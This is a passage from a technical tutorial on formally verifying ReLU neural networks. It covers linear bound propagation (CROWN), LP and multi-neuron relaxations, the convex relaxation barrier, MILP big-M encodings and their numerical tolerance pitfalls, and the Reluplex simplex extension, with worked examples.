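A slope of 1/4 gives the same bound as the LP, while a slope of 1 gives a worse bound than interval arithmetic. CROWN sets the lower line's slope a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between that line and the ReLU. Here u = 0.5 and |l| = 1.5, so CROWN uses a = 0 and gives a bound of 1. An older method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. That slope is 1/4 here, so Fast-Lin gives a better bound than CROWN on this network.

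This is not typical. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest change to an image that each method could certify as harmless, averaged over 100 images. On large ReLU networks, CROWN's average was 19% to 26% higher than Fast-Lin's. But minimising the area is only a rule of thumb for getting a tight bound on the output. Newer tools optimise the slopes for each query. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes.

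Substitution gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when terms cancel. For x between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs are stable, and substitution gives z = x − 2(x − 1/2) = 1 − x. The bounds are then exactly 0 and 0.5, whereas interval arithmetic gave −0.5 and 1.

CROWN needs bounds on every earlier pre-activation before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward pass for each layer. Zhang and colleagues put the total time at O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons each. CROWN needs no LP solver and consists mostly of matrix multiplications. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. The same procedure works for tanh and sigmoid, given a suitable line above and below each curve.

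### An LP for every neuron

A solver can get tighter bounds by minimising and maximising each pre-activation with an LP that contains the triangle constraints of all earlier layers. The first layer doesn't need this if the inputs form a box, because interval arithmetic is exact there. The aircraft networks therefore require 500 LPs, two for each of the 250 ReLUs after the first layer.

To compare the methods, suppose the running network's output z feeds into a further neuron. Its possible range is then:

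| Method | Range of z |
|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| CROWN with its standard slopes | −1 to 1 |
| linear bound propagation with the best slopes | −0.5 to 0.75 |
| LP with triangle constraints | −0.5 to 0.75 |
| true range | 0 to 0.5 |

If the further neuron computes max(0, z − 0.8), the first two methods leave it unstable because their upper bound on z − 0.8 is 0.2. The LP gives an upper bound of −0.05, so the ReLU is stable and its output can be fixed at 0. With the same bounds on earlier neurons, linear bound propagation can never give a tighter bound than the LP, because it keeps only one of the triangle's two lower edges.

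Ehlers also adds the negated property to these LPs. The bounds then only have to hold for inputs that violate the property, so they can be much tighter. With z ≥ 0.6 added to the relaxed running example, the constraint (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.6 gives x ≥ 0.2, and 1.5 − 1.5x ≥ 0.6 gives x ≤ 0.6. The pre-activation p1 is now between 0.2 and 0.6, so the first ReLU is stable and f1 = x. A second LP with this equation finds that z is at most 0.5, so z ≥ 0.6 is infeasible. This proves the property, which the first relaxation could not do.

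Planet repeats such rounds until the bounds stop changing much. Each round takes polynomial time, so no fixed number of rounds can settle every query unless P = NP. The cut network for a three-node graph from the previous section, whose true maximum is 2, shows how the method can get stuck. For each of the three edges, the upper limits of the two ReLUs always add up to 1:

```
(p + 1)/2 + (−p + 1)/2 = 1
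```

The relaxation therefore allows an output of 3 at every input. Adding the negated property z ≥ 2.5 excludes no inputs, so further rounds leave the pre-activation bounds unchanged.

### How gaps grow with depth

The bounds for one layer depend on the relaxation of the layers before it. A loose early bound makes the next triangles larger, which makes the next bounds looser still. Chaining copies of the running network, with 2z as the input to the next copy, shows the effect. The true maximum stays at 0.5 however many copies there are:

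| Copies | True maximum | LP for every neuron | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 8 |

The second copy's input lies between 0 and 1, but the LP only limits z to between −0.5 and 0.75, so the computed range for 2z is −1 to 1.5. The second copy's first ReLU therefore looks unstable, although its pre-activation is never negative. The solver then relaxes this ReLU when it could have replaced it with f = p.

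### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many relaxation methods, and it was unclear whether better algorithms of the same kind would close the remaining gap. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a method that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot give a better bound than the triangle relaxation with an LP solved to bound every neuron. This limit also applies to methods that solve the dual of the LP.

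They then computed this best possible bound directly, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that a network mislabels or can be made to mislabel by changing each pixel by at most ε. Attacks give a lower limit on this share, and proofs of robustness give an upper limit. An exact solver based on binary variables, with an hour per image, provided the reference values. These results are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that read handwritten digits:

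| Training | ε | Exact solver | Upper limit, best relaxation | Upper limit, faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on the relaxation's own bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the exact solver shows that at most 13.48% of images are vulnerable, but the best relaxation leaves 26.41% without a proof. So for at least 12.9% of test images, the network is robust but no method of this kind can prove it. The slower relaxation improves on the faster one by about nine percentage points in that row, but in the third row most of the gap to the exact answer remains, even using the exact solver's upper figure.

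A second experiment estimated the largest ε at which each image is still safe. On ten handwritten digits, for networks with normal or adversarial training, the largest ε that the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than that of the smallest successful attack. On ten colour photographs, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. This evidence is weaker because the sample is small and part of the gap could come from the attacks missing smaller perturbations that would also succeed.

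The exception is the network in the last row of the table, which was trained to minimise the relaxation's own upper bound on the error. For that network, the relaxation was nearly exact. Salman and colleagues therefore note that the barrier need not be a problem for people who can choose how to train the network. It matters more for someone who has to verify a network without retraining it.

### Relaxing several neurons together

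The barrier only applies to methods that treat each ReLU in isolation. In the running network, the false point has f1 = 0.75 and f2 = 0 at x = 0.5. Each value is allowed by its own triangle, but one inequality that involves both ReLUs excludes the combination:

```
3·f1 − 2·f2 ≤ x + 1
```

Every real run of the network satisfies this inequality. Both sides are linear between the points where a ReLU switches, so we only need to check x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the left side is 0, 0, 1.5 and 2. At the false point, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1.5. With the inequality added, the LP's maximum is exactly 0.5.

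Multi-neuron relaxations generate such inequalities automatically. The first of them, k-ReLU, relaxes up to k unstable ReLUs in a layer together, according to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. For a network with one hidden layer, relaxing all the ReLUs together gives the convex hull of the true solutions, and therefore the exact maximum. Computing that maximum cannot always be done in polynomial time unless P = NP, since the cut networks have only one hidden layer.

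*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the barrier, but it still handles one ReLU at a time. It relates f to the individual inputs of the weighted sum instead of only to p. Its fast propagation algorithm verified more cases than any method limited to the triangle relaxation could.

The network x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, illustrates the difference. Mao and colleagues calculate that the triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. At x1 = x2 = 1, the ReLU's pre-activation is 0, but the triangle allows f = 0.5. The ReLU's output can never exceed 1 − x2, and adding that inequality gives the exact bound. Constraints on p and f alone can't express this inequality because it depends on x2 separately. In the running network, each ReLU has only one input, so adding inequalities of this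 kind doesn't tighten the triangle relaxation.

Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs, however large, gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every input box. This is surprising because the maximum never decreases as either input grows, so its range over a box follows from its values at two corners. However, every convex or monotone piecewise linear function of a single input has some network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. With multi-neuron relaxations, this holds for every piecewise linear function of one input, and one hidden layer is enough.

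Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations cannot always give exact bounds either. In their example, a first layer has two ReLUs with outputs u1 and u2, and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not (1, 1), and the network's smallest output is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove that midpoint, so the lower bound is at most 0 even if the relaxation handles all the neurons in each layer jointly. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

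A relaxation that spans several layers at once can handle this example. But if we separate the two halves of the network with enough layers that only copy their inputs, the relaxation can no longer connect the halves. Mao and colleagues use such layers to show that relaxations covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% fail on some networks. They formalised all their proofs in Lean.

Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Baader and colleagues had shown that this is not true of the triangle relaxation. Mao and colleagues' result does not yield a practical method, because building the equivalent network requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. They conclude that relaxations should be one part of a complete method, such as a search that closes the remaining gap by splitting ReLUs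 into cases.

### Tightening bounds cheaply

Such a search solves many related subproblems, and each one adds constraints that could tighten the bounds throughout the network. Recomputing all the bounds every time usually takes too much computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that is now part of α,β-CROWN. Linear bound propagation has already given each neuron a linear upper and lower function of the input. When a new constraint shrinks the set of relevant inputs, the solver keeps these functions and recomputes only their largest and smallest values.

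The simpler of their two algorithms, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. On the running example, it can prove z ≤ 0.6 without an LP solver, using CROWN's standard slopes:

```
x in [−1, 1]:      z ≤ (x + 1)/2     a violation needs x ≥ 0.2
x in [0.2, 1]:     first ReLU stable, f1 = x
                   z ≤ 1 − x         a violation needs x ≤ 0.4
x in [0.2, 0.4]:   second ReLU stable, f2 = 0
                   z = x ≤ 0.4       no violation is possible
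```

When a linear constraint involves several inputs, a simple formula gives a new limit for each input by assuming that all the others take the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. The box formed by these limits usually still contains some points that violate the constraint.

Complete clipping avoids this loss. It optimises each neuron's linear function over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. This is an LP whose dual has a single unknown multiplier when there is only one constraint besides the box. The algorithm finds the exact optimum by sorting the points where the dual changes slope, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

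In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, while Gurobi, limited to ten simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, repeating the full bound propagation took about 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored functions took 0.3 seconds. Across their benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

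## Exact encodings with binary variables

A relaxation leaves some true properties unproved, because linear constraints on real-valued variables can't describe a ReLU exactly. Adding a binary variable d for each ReLU removes this limit, with d = 1 when the ReLU is active and d = 0 when it is inactive. The query then becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose MILP solvers are much older than neural network verification, so anyone who can write down the constraints can get an exact answer without building a verifier.

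### The big-M constraints

For an unstable ReLU with bounds l ≤ p ≤ u, the usual encoding is:

```
f ≥ 0
f ≥ p
f ≤ u·d
f ≤ p − l·(1 − d)
d = 0 or d = 1
```

The first two lines are the convex half of the ReLU condition. The next two limit f from above, and d determines which of them restricts f.

- If d = 0, the third line becomes f ≤ 0. Together with f ≥ 0 this gives f = 0, and f ≥ p then gives p ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. The fourth line becomes 0 ≤ p − l, which is true because l is a valid lower bound.
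- If d = 1, the fourth line becomes f ≤ p. Together with f ≥ p this gives f = p, and f ≥ 0 then gives p ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active. The third line becomes p ≤ u, which is true because u is a valid upper bound.

Every solution is therefore a true pair of values. Conversely, every true pair satisfies the constraints, with d = 0 if p ≤ 0 and d = 1 if p ≥ 0. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* and notes that encoding each ReLU separately in this way is exact for the whole network, provided all bounds are valid.

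These are called big-M constraints, after the large constant M traditionally used to switch a constraint off. Here u and −l take the place of M. Stable ReLUs don't need d, because a linear equation already describes them.

The running network has −1 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 and −1.5 ≤ p2 ≤ 0.5, so its MILP is:

```
maximise   z = f1 − 2·f2
subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
           f1 ≥ 0    f1 ≥ x          f1 ≤ d1         f1 ≤ x + (1 − d1)
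           f2 ≥ 0    f2 ≥ x − 1/2    f2 ≤ 0.5·d2     f2 ≤ x − 1/2 + 1.5·(1 − d2)
           d1, d2 = 0 or 1
```

The four settings of d1 and d2 are the four activation patterns. The optimum is z = 0.5, at x = 0.5, f1 = 0.5, f2 = 0 and d1 = 1. At this point, p2 = 0, so d2 can be either 0 or 1. If we add z ≥ 0.6 to the constraints instead of maximising z, the program has no solution, so the answer is UNSAT.

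A MILP solver first solves the LP in which every d can take any value from 0 to 1. It then fixes individual d's to 0 or 1 and solves further LPs. For the running network, the first LP gives an upper bound of 0.75. Setting d1 = 0 lowers the bound to 0, and setting d1 = 1 lowers it to 0.5, so the solver never has to fix d2. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that the search can also stop early, because the best upper bound so far is always valid. For example, a search to prove z ≤ 0.6 can stop once the upper bound falls below 0.6.

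### Fractional values of d

Relaxing d in this way gives exactly the triangle relaxation. The third constraint implies d ≥ f/u. Since l is negative, substituting the smallest possible d into the fourth constraint gives the loosest limit on f:

```
f ≤ p − l + l·d ≤ p − l + l·f/u
```

Solving for f gives f ≤ u·(p − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle. Conversely, setting d = f/u satisfies all the constraints at any point of the triangle. The example network's false maximum, at x = 0.5 and f1 = 0.75, has d1 = 0.75.

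The triangle is only as tight as the bounds behind it. Suppose someone skips the bound computation for the first ReLU and uses −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1. These bounds are valid, so the MILP's maximum is still 0.5. But the relaxation now allows f1 up to (x + 10)/2, which at x = 0.5 is 5.25:

| Bounds on p1 | Upper limit on f1 | Relaxed maximum of z | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | (x + 1)/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
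| −10 and 10 | (x + 10)/2 | 5.25 | 0.5 |
| −1,000 and 1,000 | (x + 1,000)/2 | 500.25 | 0.5 |

With the tight bounds, the first LP proves z ≤ 0.8. With the looser bounds, the solver has to fix d1 first and solve two more LPs. That is little extra work here, but in a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs, a weak relaxation can force the solver to fix many more variables before it can discard a case.

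### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Invalid bounds are worse than loose ones because they can produce false proofs. The property z ≤ 0.4 is false for the running network, which outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5. Suppose a mistake sets the upper bound on p1 to 0.3. The constraints then require x = f1 ≤ 0.3 when d1 = 1 and x ≤ 0 when d1 = 0, so the encoding excludes every input that violates the property. The query z ≥ 0.4 is therefore UNSAT, and the solver wrongly reports that the property holds.

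Such a mistake can come from rounding errors, a bug in the bound computation, or reusing bounds computed for a smaller set of inputs. One partial safeguard is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every pre-activation lies within its bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition that makes this kind of check. The check can expose an invalid bound but can't show that all the bounds are valid.

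Very large bounds can lead to wrong answers because solvers compute with rounded numbers and accept values of d that are only close to 0 or 1. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, has a default tolerance of 10⁻⁵, according to its documentation page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. A value of d = 0.000009999 therefore counts as 0, and the constraint f ≤ 1,000,000·d then allows f = 9.999. If the running network's first ReLU has bounds of ±1,000,000, the solver may return x = 0, f1 = 9.999 and f2 = 0 as a violation with z = 9.999, even though the real output at x = 0 is 0.

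Much smaller constants can cause the same problem near d = 1. With bounds of ±20,000 and d1 = 0.999992, the fourth constraint allows f1 to exceed p1 by 0.16. At x = 0.5, z can then reach 0.66, which appears to violate z ≤ 0.6. With the correct bounds of ±1, the same d1 allows f1 to exceed p1 by only 0.000008.

Lowering the tolerance helps only up to a point. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, the minimum is 10⁻⁹, and very tight settings can slow the solver considerably. At that minimum, a constant of 1,000,000 still allows an error of 0.001. CPLEX, another commercial solver, has the same default of 10⁻⁵, according to IBM's *integrality tolerance*. It accepts a tolerance of 0, but rounding may still leave small deviations. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes a setting that makes the solver look for solutions that remain almost feasible after rounding d to a whole number. This setting reduces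 these errors but does not always prevent them, and it slows the solver modestly.

The tolerance on d only adds false solutions, which one can detect by running the network on the returned input. Very large constants can also cause the solver to report a feasible problem as infeasible, which in a verification query would falsely prove that the property holds. In one of Gurobi's examples, a script multiplies or divides the columns of an LP by random factors of up to 10⁸. In exact arithmetic this only changes the units, but the solver reports "infeasible or unbounded" for a problem whose optimum it had found before. That example is extreme, with coefficients from 3 × 10⁻¹³ to 10¹⁵. Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

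### Logical and indicator constraints

Other exact encodings avoid the constants. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true/false variables with a procedure for linear arithmetic, so it accepts the two cases directly:

```
d is true    implies    p ≥ 0  and  f = p
d is false   implies    p ≤ 0  and  f = 0
```

Gokavarapu proves that, given valid bounds, this encoding has a solution exactly when the big-M encoding does. Unlike big-M, it doesn't need bounds, so an invalid bound can't make it unsound. SMT solvers also commonly use exact fractions, which avoids the tolerance problem. But while d is undecided, the encoding sets no linear upper limit on f, so the solver may have to decide many ReLUs before it finds a contradiction. This helps explain why Ehlers found the plain encoding too slow and added the triangle's inequalities.

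MILP solvers support the same idea through indicator constraints. The user keeps f ≥ 0 and f ≥ p and declares that d = 0 implies f ≤ 0 and d = 1 implies f ≤ p. Gurobi describes indicator constraints as potentially more accurate than big-M, but often slower. *Indicator Constraints*, by the maker of the AIMMS modelling system, recommends them mainly when big-M constraints cause numerical trouble.

Bounds still matter with indicator constraints. According to a reply on Gurobi's support forum, the solver may translate these constraints into big-M constraints, and good bounds on the variables help it do so. Without any bounds, the relaxation contains only the convex half of each ReLU, and z has no upper limit in the running network. Interval arithmetic provides bounds for ReLUs with very little computation, so big-M with tight constants is usually the better starting point.

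### Stronger encodings for neurons with several inputs

Like the triangle relaxation, big-M constraints use only p, not the individual inputs that determine it. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show how this weakens the relaxation using the neuron f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the pre-activation p is −0.5, so the true output is 0. But with p bounded between −1.5 and 0.5, the relaxed big-M constraints allow f = 0.25 at this point when d = 0.5.

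The error can grow with the number of inputs. If a neuron adds ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and five of them are 1 and five are −1, the sum is 0. The ReLU then outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 5. A relaxation that accounts for each input separately can be exact at this point, because the point is a corner of the input box.

One way to get the tightest relaxation of a single neuron is to split its input vector x into two copies, x⁰ for the inactive case and x¹ for the active case. For a neuron with weights w, bias b and inputs between L and U, this extended formulation is:

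```
x = x⁰ + x¹
w·x⁰ + b·(1 − d) ≤ 0           L·(1 − d) ≤ x⁰ ≤ U·(1 − d)
f = w·x¹ + b·d ≥ 0             L·d ≤ x¹ ≤ U·d
d = 0 or d = 1
```

If d = 1, then x⁰ must be 0, so x¹ = x and f = w·x + b. If d = 0, then x¹ must be 0, so f is 0 too. The disadvantage is size, because every neuron needs its own copy of the whole previous layer. For the inputs and hidden layers of the aircraft networks, Anderson and colleagues' formula gives 13,055 continuous variables, compared with 305 for big-M. Anderson and colleagues add that such formulations also tend to perform worse than expected in simplex-based solvers.

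Their own formulation has the same strength but no copies. It adds one inequality for every subset I of the neuron's inputs:

```
f ≤ Σ w_i·(x_i − low_i·(1 − d))  +  (b + Σ w_i·high_i)·d
    (sum over i in I)                   (sum over i not in I)
```

Here low_i and high_i are the ends of input i's range that make w_i·x_i smallest and largest. If d = 1, the right side is the weighted sum with some terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least p. If d = 0, every remaining term is non-negative, so the inequality allows f = 0. The two upper limits in the big-M encoding are the cases where I contains no inputs or all of them.

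In the two-input example, the empty set gives f ≤ 0.5·d, and the set containing only the second input gives f ≤ x2 − 0.5·d. Averaging the two gives f ≤ 0.5·x2, which excludes the false point.

A neuron with 50 inputs has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵, which gives too many inequalities to write down in advance. The solver therefore starts with big-M and solves the relaxation. For each neuron, it then looks for the inequality that the current solution violates most. It can consider each input separately: an input belongs in I if its term in the first sum, at the current values of x and d, is smaller than its term in the second. The search therefore takes time proportional to the number of inputs. If the solver finds a violated inequality, it adds that inequality and solves the relaxation again.

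Anderson and colleagues tested these encodings on two networks for handwritten digits, each with 692 ReLUs. For each network they took 100 images and checked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could turn the label into a particular wrong one. They used Gurobi with a limit of 30 minutes. Training for the second network included a penalty on large weights. The averages, which are geometric means, were:

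| Encoding | Standard training | Training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| big-M with inequalities added on demand | 174 s | 9 s |
| extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| big-M | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| big-M, without Gurobi's own added inequalities | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |

On the first network, plain big-M timed out on 79 of the 100 images, and the extended formulation timed out on 19. The penalty reversed their order. It also raised the share of ReLUs that bounds could prove stable from 27.8% to 73.1%, which removed many binary variables. The tightest relaxation of each neuron does not guarantee the tightest relaxation of the whole network, so these results support the method better than the theory alone does. However, they cover only one small architecture.

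### Scaling up in 2017

Tjeng and colleagues showed how far plain big-M can go with good bounds. Earlier MILP verifiers had used similar constraints. The main changes were in how they computed the constants:

1. They used interval arithmetic first and solved LPs only for neurons that still looked unstable.
2. They computed bounds for the small box around each image instead of for all possible images.
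3. They used separate values for l and u. Several earlier verifiers had used −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u.

They then removed each change in turn and measured the effect on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, again allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel:

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | LPs in the search | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three changes | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
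| LPs for every neuron | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| bounds for all possible images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| bounds of −M and M | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The figures are averages per image, and the third row excludes about an hour of bound computation that all the images share. The full version spends almost all its time computing bounds, which settled the query for more than 95% of the images without fixing any binary variables.

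This verifier determined the network's exact adversarial error for the first time. For 4.38% of the test images, the label is already wrong or some permitted change makes it wrong, and the rest are provably robust. A strong gradient-based attack had found violations for 4.11%, while the best earlier proof method could not prove robustness for 5.82%. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

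The number of ReLUs turned out to be a poor guide to the difficulty. "Certified" training in this table means that training minimised an upper bound on the worst-case error:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| small convolutional | adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
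| two hidden layers | adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| one hidden layer | certified, another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but verifying the second took almost 40 times as long. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs. Its verification reached the 20-minute limit on 16% of the images, so its average time understates the difficulty. Setting the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its output weights to zero reduced the timeouts to 3% of the images, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

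Verification time depends on more than the number of unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues also used bounds to rule out labels whose score could never be the highest, and verification was faster for networks where this often succeeded. Their largest network, which classifies colour photographs, has 107,496 ReLUs. About 1,900 of these were unstable, but verification took only 15 seconds per image. However, the network mislabels 73% of the test images even when they are unaltered, so robustness was in question for only about a quarter of them.

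Solve time also depended on the solver. On the first network in the table, Gurobi took 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Where MILP is used in 2026

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite MILP solver speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and faster hardware combined. Yet the leading verifiers no longer use a general MILP solver as their main component. They mostly run their own search with fast bounding methods on graphics processors.

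Verifiers still use MILP when networks or subproblems are small. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with constants from its own bound propagation. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, includes MILP solving among several techniques. Bright, in seventh place, can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver during its search.

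Exact encodings are also useful when the network is part of a larger optimisation problem. Anderson and colleagues mention decision problems in which a trained network computes the objective, such as choosing the action with the highest predicted value. A MILP can combine the network with any other linear constraints on the decision. Vidal and Ferry survey other uses of MILP and related methods, including checking fairness, explaining individual decisions, and compressing a network while provably preserving its behaviour.

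## Extending the simplex method to ReLU constraints

A MILP solver settles a ReLU by fixing its binary variable, and every variable it has to fix can double the number of cases. The simplex method instead starts from values that violate some of the bounds and repairs the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues extended this approach to ReLUs in an algorithm called Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex". Reluplex lets f differ from max(0, p) temporarily, then repairs the pair by changing p or f. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when repairs keep failing.

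### The added rules

Reluplex keeps the tableau, the bounds and the current values of the ordinary simplex method. It also stores a list of pairs (p, f), one per ReLU, and gives every f a lower bound of 0. The simplex rules for pivots, updates and failure stay the same. Five rules deal with the pairs, where a "broken" pair is one with f ≠ max(0, p):

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
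| update p | the pair is broken, p is non-basic, f ≥ 0 | sets p to f |
| update f | the pair is broken, f is non-basic | sets f to max(0, p) |
| pivot for a ReLU | p or f is basic | swaps it with a non-basic variable in its row |
| split | the bounds allow p to take either sign | creates two subproblems, with p ≤ 0 and p ≥ 0 |
| success | all bounds hold and no pair is broken | returns SAT |

The third rule exists because the solver can only change non-basic variables directly. Albarghouthi adds that the solver should not swap p with its own partner f, a condition the original rules leave out. If one of them is basic and its row contains the other, changing one also changes the other, so the repair may achieve nothing.

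The split rule printed in 2017 also needs an addition, because it changes only the bounds on p. The bound p ≥ 0 does not force f to equal p, so a problem with every ReLU split would still not be an ordinary LP. The version that Albarghouthi gives adds f = p to the active case and f = 0 to the inactive case.

### A query solved without a split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and an output y. To avoid confusion with the running example, the ReLUs here are called A and B:

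```
pA = x      fA = max(0, pA)
pB = −x     fB = max(0, pB)
y  = fA + fB
```

The paper describes the output as always equal to the input, but these equations compute |x|. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Since x and |x| are equal on that input range, the mistake does not affect the result.

Each linear equation gets a new basic variable whose lower and upper bounds are both 0:

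```
a1 = −x + pA
a2 =  x + pB
a3 = −fA − fB + y
```

All values start at 0, so the only violation is that y is below 0.5. The solver raises y to 0.5, which also raises a3 to 0.5. To bring a3 back to 0, it swaps a3 with fA, and the third row becomes:

```
fA = −fB + y − a3
```

Setting a3 to 0 gives fA = 0.5. All bounds now hold, so the ordinary simplex method would stop here. But pA is still 0, so pair A is broken. Since pA is non-basic, the solver can raise it to 0.5 to match fA. This repairs the pair but raises a1 to 0.5. The solver swaps a1 with x and sets a1 back to 0:

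```
x  = pA − a1
a2 = pA + pB − a1
fA = −fB + y − a3
```

Now x is 0.5, and a2 has risen to 0.5. A last swap, of a2 with pB, gives the final tableau:

```
x  = pA − a1
pB = −pA + a1 + a2
fA = −fB + y − a3
```

The values after each repair were:

| After | x | pA | fA | pB | fB | y | a1 | a2 | a3 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y |
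| raising y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 |
| repairing a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pair A |
| updating pA | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 |
| repairing a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 |
| repairing a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5. The solver never had to decide whether either ReLU was active.

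### Repairs that go in circles

The result depended on which variable in pair A the solver changed. In the third row of the table, it could have lowered fA to 0 instead of raising pA. Since fA is basic there, the solver first has to swap it, for instance with y, which gives y = fA + fB + a3. Setting fA to 0 then lowers y to 0, below its lower bound. If the simplex method repairs y by swapping it with fA again, fA returns to 0.5 and all the values are the same as before. A solver that kept making these choices would never finish.

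Reluplex prevents this by counting how often it has repaired each pair or pivoted for it, and splitting the ReLU when the count reaches a cap. Katz and colleagues used a cap of 5, which they found by experiment. In the example, the active case of ReLU A adds the equation fA = pA, so the solver can no longer change one without the other.

The cap on repairs guarantees that the solver terminates. Between two repairs, the simplex method takes finitely many steps if it uses a rule such as Bland's. The solver repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before splitting it, and it never splits the same ReLU twice on one branch of the search. In the worst case, it splits every ReLU and is left with one LP per activation pattern, so the method is also complete.

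The solver's SAT and UNSAT answers are both sound. If the answer is SAT, the final values satisfy the original problem, because pivots only rearrange equations, updates keep the equations true, and bounds only get tighter. If the query has a solution, no pivot or update can remove it, and every split keeps it in at least one of the two subproblems, depending on the sign of p. That subproblem can never end in UNSAT, so the solver cannot report UNSAT for the whole query.

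These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but the implementation used floating-point numbers for speed. It checked the accumulated rounding error, though Katz and colleagues say these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### Deriving bounds from the property

Repairs are good at finding solutions. Proving that none exists depends more on bounds, which Reluplex derives from the rows of the tableau during the search. For a row x_i = Σ c_j·x_j, the lower bound is

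```
sum of c_j · (lower bound of x_j)  over all positive c_j
  +  sum of c_j · (upper bound of x_j)  over all negative c_j
```

and the upper bound uses the opposite ends. This is interval arithmetic, but pivots rearrange the rows, so it can also run backwards through the network, from the property towards the input.

In the running example, the query z ≥ 0.6 gives a lower bound on z. A pivot can turn the row z = f1 − 2·f2 into f1 = z + 2·f2, and the bounds then tighten each other:

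```
round 1:   f1 ≥ 0.6 + 2·0   = 0.6     first ReLU active, so x = f1 ≥ 0.6
           p2 ≥ 0.6 − 0.5   = 0.1     second ReLU active, so f2 = p2 ≥ 0.1
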